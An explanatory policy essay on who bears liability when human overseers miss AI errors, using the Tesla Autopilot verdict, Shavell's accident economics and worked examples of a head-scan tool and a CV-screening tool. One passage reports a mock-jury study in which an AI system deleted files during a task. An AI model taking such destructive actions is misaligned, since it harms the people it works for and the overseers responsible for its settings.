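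On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish and deter. Tesla said it would appeal, so the amount it finally pays may differ.

The jury placed most of the blame on the driver but also held the manufacturer liable. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if a European court found the car defective, the victims could claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover a share from the driver. For the same losses, the manufacturer would initially owe $129 million instead of $43 million, but the directive provides no punitive damages. European courts would also probably value the losses much lower.

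#### What this means for overseers in Europe

Two famous cases show that an overseer can take most of the blame even when the company pays, but they don't show how often this happens. The directive protects the injured patient from this problem but not the radiologist, who may still face disciplinary proceedings or a criminal investigation. The radiologist is less likely to have to pay, because many European countries limit what employers can recover from staff who make ordinary mistakes.

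In the hiring example, the employer bears most of the legal risk for a tool that another company designed. The employer still had some control, because it chose the tool and set the recruiters' workload. A recruiter who has to review 60 cases an hour is much closer to the person Elish describes.

If the hiring tool's log records only who clicked "approve", the recruiter will look responsible for every error. The log should also record how many cases were waiting and how much time the employer allowed for each review, so that a court can see who created the conditions in which the recruiter missed the error.

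## Whether liability gives providers enough reason to comply

A provider that designs oversight badly may have to pay compensation when an overseer misses an error. In theory, this gives it a reason to design oversight well, but only if six things are true:

1. The provider can make oversight better.
2. Someone notices the failures and traces them to the provider.
3. The law compensates the harm.
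4. The provider pays, and not the deployer, the overseer or an insurer.
5. The expected payments exceed the cost of better oversight.
6. The provider responds with a better design and not with better disclaimers.

Partial weaknesses in liability multiply. For example, if victims trace half of the harm to the provider, the law compensates half of the traced harm, and the provider bears half of the compensation, then the provider pays for only one eighth of the harm.

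### What a provider saves by preventing harm

The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts from what accidents cost society as a whole:

total cost = x + p(x) × h,

where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. Society is best off where the total is lowest, so another euro of precaution is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one euro of expected harm. A provider that pays for all the harm has the same total to minimise. If it pays only a share s, it minimises x + s × p(x) × h and spends too little.

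Suppose, hypothetically, that the provider of the head-scan tool could spend 400,000 euros on a redesign that prevents 2 million euros of harm to patients, a net gain to society of 1.6 million euros. If claims against the provider succeed 25% of the time and cover 60% of the loss, the provider pays for only 15% of the harm. The redesign would save it 300,000 euros in liability, which is less than the redesign costs, so it keeps the old design.

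| Claims that succeed | Share of the loss covered | Saved by the redesign | Does the provider redesign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | €300,000 | No |
| 35% | 60% | €420,000 | Yes |
| 25% | 100% | €500,000 | Yes |
| 2% | 100% | €40,000 | No |

In this example, the provider has enough reason to act if it expects to pay for slightly more than 20% of the harm. An expected fine of more than 100,000 euros would also make up the shortfall. Shavell's general solution is to raise damages when injurers often escape liability. If only one claim in four succeeds, each successful claim should bring four times the loss. European courts rarely award more than the loss, so this solution is mostly unavailable.

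A redesign saves the provider more if it ends the provider's liability altogether. Suppose the old design causes 3 million euros of harm and the new one 1 million. If courts consider the old design defective and the new one safe, the redesign saves 15% of the full 3 million, or 450,000 euros, and the provider goes ahead. Shavell finds the same jump in liability under negligence rules, where a careful party pays no damages.

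However, the jump disappears if courts can tell which injuries the redesign would have prevented, because the provider then pays only 15% of 2 million under the old design. It also shrinks if the provider cannot predict which design a court will accept, and nobody can predict that while "effective" oversight has no settled meaning.

### How much of the harm the provider pays for

Providers can improve oversight, for example with better alerts, but they do not control staffing or working hours. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so, so the same people should have both. On that principle, the provider should be liable for harm caused by a misleading screen, and the employer for harm caused by giving a recruiter 60 cases an hour.

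Victims in Europe have seldom sued under product liability law. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, cite a study that found only 547 court cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, little more than one per country a year. The new Product Liability Directive makes evidence easier to obtain, so the number may rise. But Wei and colleagues expect patients will often sue the doctor or hospital instead when a defect is hard to prove.

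Suing can also cost victims more than they would recover. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident causes harm of 100, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the probability of the accident from 100% to 1%. The victim does not sue, so the injurer takes no precaution, although the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented almost all the harm. Many rejected job applicants are in the same position as this victim, because the chance of one job is rarely worth years in court.

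Missing records make liability claims even harder to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If courts followed this advice, providers would benefit much less from keeping few records.

The hiring example shows how far liability can fall short when the law compensates little of the harm. Suppose a better screen rescued 1,360 more applicants a year across ten employers, and each lost chance was worth 3,000 euros. That would prevent about 4.1 million euros of harm a year. If one in a hundred of those applicants would otherwise have obtained full compensation from the provider, the screen would save the provider about 41,000 euros a year. The provider would need almost ten years to recover compliance costs of 400,000 euros.

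Blame may also fall on someone or something other than the provider. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI, and some assigned part of it to the AI system itself. One juror assigned 35% of the fault to a system that had deleted files, while noting that it could do so only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The system has no money, so someone else has to pay that 35%, and the paper examines whether the blame moves to the user or the victim. Juries rarely decide civil cases in Europe, but judges may share these intuitions.

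Criminal law can place the blame on the overseer without penalizing the provider. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) cites the American *Riad* case, in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash.

The most direct evidence on whether liability changes design comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament. It finds "no evidence" that product liability has increased investment in safety, but finds that safety law and reputation do matter. The finding on liability concerns the 1985 rules, which so few victims used that they could hardly have had a measurable effect. It is therefore a good reason to doubt those rules but a weaker reason to doubt liability in general. On the invented figures, liability gives the provider of the head-scan tool slightly too little reason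 to comply, and the provider of the CV-screening tool far too little.

### When provider, deployer and overseer can all take care

Dividing liability among several parties can leave each with too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital could prevent 500,000 euros of harm by spending 300,000 on another radiologist. If the law always makes it pay half of the harm, the hospital would save only 250,000 by hiring one, so it does not. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can avoid this problem because, if everyone else has been careful, the hospital knows it would have to pay the full 500,000 for its own carelessness.

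*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) applies this idea to machines with a human operator. In the paper's model, operators and victims bear the losses caused by their own carelessness. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays for all the remaining harm, even if the machine had no defect. Without this rule, a careful operator would have no reason to pay extra for a safer machine, because the operator is not liable for the accidents it would prevent. A hospital that follows the instructions is in the same position when it chooses between two head-scan tools.

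Once the manufacturer pays for the remaining accidents, it profits from preventing them, and competition should make the safer machine cheaper. The hospital might still use the tool too often because it does not pay for those accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers correct this by charging by use, which for this tool would mean a fee per scan.

Their rule has a serious weakness when applied to oversight. The manufacturer pays nothing if the operator was careless, and their examples of carelessness include ignoring the machine's alerts. But a radiologist who gets fifty false alarms a day may ignore alerts because the provider designed them badly. If a court called the radiologist careless, the provider would escape liability because of its own bad design. Shavell notes that people can control their general habits of attention but not every momentary lapse. A court could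 apply that distinction by looking at months of a radiologist's work instead of only the missed scan.

The overseer's own liability also affects how often they step in. Wei and colleagues model a doctor who uses an AI system that gives no explanations. If the doctor agrees with a wrong output, they may share liability with the manufacturer. If they reject a correct one, they bear all of it. Let p be the probability that the system is right, L the full liability, and S what the doctor pays for wrongly agreeing. Agreeing costs the doctor (1 − p) × S on average and disagreeing costs p × L, so agreeing is cheaper whenever

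p > S / (S + L).

If the doctor would pay half of the full liability for wrongly agreeing, agreeing is legally safer whenever the tool has more than a one-third chance of being right. A radiologist who gave the tool a 40% chance of being right about a scan would therefore be safer agreeing with it, even though it was probably wrong. Liability rules meant to protect patients can thus make overseers want more evidence before they correct an error.

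### Better design or better disclaimers

Wei and colleagues expect good explanations to solve this problem. A doctor who can check the system's reasoning becomes fully responsible for judging it, and can reduce their liability by finding its errors. In the model, if the explanations are perfect, checking each output is worthwhile for any doctor at least half as diligent as a perfect one.

This result depends on two doubtful assumptions in the model. The first is that explanations help doctors find errors, which experiments have not reliably shown. The second is that errors are easier to find in a more accurate system, although they may well be harder.

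Explanations also appeal to manufacturers because they move liability to the doctor. Wei and colleagues conclude that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy. They welcome this because the doctor gains control along with responsibility. But suppose the provider of the head-scan tool adds a coloured map showing which parts of the image influenced the result. If radiologists catch no more errors with the map, it serves only as a disclaimer. Courts should let an explanation shift blame only if the provider can show that it helps radiologists find errors.

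Providers can also use cheaper disclaimers, such as a longer list of warnings or a box the radiologist ticks to confirm that they have reviewed the scan. These are unlikely to protect the provider of the head-scan tool from an injured patient's claim. They are more useful to the provider of the CV-screening tool, because a claim against it would most likely come from an employer that has signed its contract.

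### When the provider cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, so it may ignore the part of a possible loss that exceeds its assets. Suppose a start-up with 1 million euros sells the head-scan tool, and a faulty update could injure twenty patients at a cost of 500,000 euros each. Better testing would cost 200,000 euros and reduce the probability of these injuries from 5% to 1%. That would prevent 400,000 euros of expected harm but save the start-up only 40,000, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first million. Higher damages would not increase that saving, so they would not change the start-up's decision.

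Shavell discusses several remedies for this. The law can require companies to hold a minimum amount of capital, but this also excludes small companies with useful products. It can extend liability to a richer party with some control over the risk. For example, a hospital that might have to pay has a strong reason not to buy a tool without test results. The law can also require the provider to buy insurance.

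### Strict liability for a single operator

Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm it causes even if no one proves it was at fault. In 2020, members of the European Parliament called for such a rule for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In Bertolini's more developed version, victims would claim from a single operator, which controls the system and benefits economically from it. The operator could recover money from other companies in the supply chain and would cover its costs through insurance and prices.

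Bertolini compares strict liability with three other options for the AI Liability Directive, a proposal the Commission has since withdrawn. These were to drop it, keep it unchanged, or turn it into a fault-based rule for high-risk AI systems. Bertolini prefers strict liability but accepts the fault-based rule as an improvement. In Bertolini's view, keeping the proposal unchanged would be even worse than dropping it, because it would add complexity and obstruct better legislation.

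Under strict liability, an injured patient would not have to argue about whether oversight was "effective" or whether the screen or the radiologist was at fault. If this raised the success rate of claims from 25% to 60%, and compensation still covered 60% of the loss, the redesign would save the provider of the head-scan tool 720,000 euros. Strict liability would also give the provider a reason to improve parts of the design that a court could never assess.

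Whether strict liability gives providers a reason to comply depends on who counts as the operator. If the hospital is the operator, strict liability affects the provider only if the hospital recovers money from it or buys another tool. Bertolini allows for a version that covers both the provider and the deployer, which would fit Article 14 better. Courts would still have to decide whether the tool caused the injury, since a radiologist working alone might have missed the same bleed. *Acting with AI* accepts strict or product liability where AI serves purely as a tool, but argues that courts must look more closely when harm arises from sustained interaction in which the person and the system share authority. For rejected job applicants, strict liability would change little unless the law also compensated the lost chance of being hired.

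### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would pay injured patients even if the provider went bankrupt, and it could restore the provider's reason to be careful. Suppose the start-up has to insure the full 10 million euros at a premium equal to the expected harm. If the insurer can see how well the start-up tests its updates, spending 200,000 euros on better testing cuts the premium from 500,000 euros to 100,000.

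However, if the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same, better testing doesn't lower the start-up's premium. Compulsory insurance then weakens the start-up's incentive to take care, because the company no longer risks losing its own million. Shavell therefore regards compulsory cover as most attractive when insurers can observe the precautions companies take.

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a similar conclusion about professional firms that promise to pay if their staff fail to catch an AI system's errors. Such a promise can show clients that the firm has skilled overseers, because a firm with poor ones would expect to pay more often. In Bauer's model, the range of contracts for which one promise can distinguish good firms from bad ones grows with

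W + (1 + λ) × q × K,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capacity, λ is the insurer's mark-up, and q is the probability that an audit reveals the overseers' real ability. With 1 million euros of capital, 10 million of cover and a mark-up of 20%, the result is 7 million if audits succeed half the time but only 1 million if the insurer never looks. Cover without audits therefore does not widen the range at all. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which could gain from demand for such audits, and the result comes from a model and not from insurers' records.

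An obligation to insure also works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Bauer reports that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. New AI policies appeared in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the eight figures per organisation. The exclusions might affect a CV-screening tool built on a language model but not a head-scan tool that only classifies images. If the law required cover before insurers knew how to assess oversight, good products could become unaffordable or disappear from the market. Requiring cover first for systems that can injure people would give insurers time to learn.

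### Contract terms

Contracts can give providers a reason to build good oversight before a failure occurs. A hospital could pay more for a tool if its radiologists catch at least 66% of planted errors, or the provider could promise a fixed payment each time the oversight functions fail. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, another of Bauer's papers, models how large that payment must be. If each failure costs the hospital 100,000 euros and the hospital can prove only half of the failures, the provider must promise 200,000 euros per proven failure to cover the hospital's losses on average. The provider must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

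Countries differ on how they enforce agreed payments for breach of contract. Since the 2015 *Cavendish* judgment, English courts have allowed such a payment to exceed the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party receiving it. German judges cannot reduce a penalty that a merchant has promised in the course of business, while Austrian judges can. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, no court is known to have recognised maintaining professional capability as a legitimate interest.

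The paper also predicts that a deep and long withdrawal of insurance could lead courts in some countries to enforce only actual losses, and that they might continue to do so after insurance returns. This prediction depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how courts behave, so it is a weak basis for policy.

A more basic problem is that a contract can only divide the costs that fall on the two companies. If the employer and the provider together pay for 5% of the harm to applicants, even a perfectly drafted contract gives them no financial reason to prevent the other 95%. Contract terms therefore help the hospital, which is likely to face claims when patients are injured, much more than they help the rejected applicants.

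### Public procurement

Public hospitals and city councils could refuse to buy a high-risk AI system unless the provider publishes how often overseers catch its errors. In the head-scan example, redesigning the system would leave the provider 100,000 euros worse off, so one hospital group's order could make the redesign worthwhile if it brought in more than that in profit. The provider would have this incentive before any patient was injured or won a lawsuit, and private hospitals that buy the same version would also benefit.

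EU procurement law lets public buyers consider quality as well as price, but a hospital with a tight budget may still choose the cheaper tool. A council without expert staff may be persuaded by a high detection rate on an easy test. Public buyers could reduce this problem by sharing a set of secret test cases and a small team to run them. Public buyers have less influence over CV-screening tools, because private employers can choose their own.

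### Proof of effectiveness before sale

Green's proposal to require evidence before use does not depend on victims going to court. The economic case for it is strongest in hiring. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that liability uses what victims know about how they were harmed, while regulation may work better when the state has to find this out. A rejected applicant usually knows neither that the tool made a mistake nor that a recruiter missed it. A test with planted errors can reveal both failures before anyone misses out on a job.

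It is hard to decide how much proof is enough and who should check it. A regulator knows less than the provider about what it would cost to reduce errors, so it may set a pass mark that is too low to matter or too high for any affordable tool to meet. An independent tester would be more convincing than the provider and could publish results for employers to compare, but would cost more.

Even a good result is weak evidence of the oversight applicants actually get if the employer later doubles the recruiters' caseload. Employers therefore still need their own incentive to maintain oversight, and liability for discrimination provides some of it.

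### Whether more liability would do harm

Opponents of new liability rules argue that the existing ones are sufficient. In May 2025, the European Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the AI Liability Directive as redundant, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The new Product Liability Directive makes this argument much stronger for injured patients than for rejected applicants, who mostly cannot use it.

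Bertolini answers the related complaint about overregulation by pointing to national laws. Without a common EU rule, each country may write its own, and a company that sells across Europe then has to follow all of them. Germany already had a law on automated driving when the study appeared, and Italy was considering a bill on AI.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell reports estimates that, on average, legal and other administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance can compensate people far more cheaply, so liability is worth its extra cost only if it makes companies more careful. If providers respond mainly by adding disclaimers, society pays for the lawsuits without becoming much safer.

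More liability could also drive useful products off the market. Suppose the head-scan tool prevents 10 million euros of harm a year by speeding up treatment, but causes 2 million through missed bleeds that no affordable redesign would prevent. If the provider earns 1.5 million a year before compensation and has to pay the full 2 million, it will stop selling the tool unless hospitals pay more. Patients would then lose a net benefit of 8 million euros a year. This is a good argument against strict liability for medical tools whose benefits hospitals cannot fully pay for, but a weaker one against liability for defects, because a provider with a sound design would not have to pay compensation.

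Uncertainty about the legal standard can also make companies too cautious. Shavell shows that when courts may misjudge how careful a company was, the company tends to take more precautions than are worthwhile. In oversight, some of these precautions could do harm. A provider that fears lawsuits might send an alert about every slightly unusual scan, and radiologists would learn to ignore the alerts. Doctors might order unnecessary tests to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive medicine.

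Liability will most likely lead the provider of the CV-screening tool to add paperwork, because the expected damages are low and the standard is vague. A signed form stating that a recruiter reviewed the case costs far less than a better screen, and a court may be unable to tell whether the form or the screen protected applicants. Legislators should therefore require a credible test of oversight before they raise damages, so that a provider cannot satisfy a court with the form alone.
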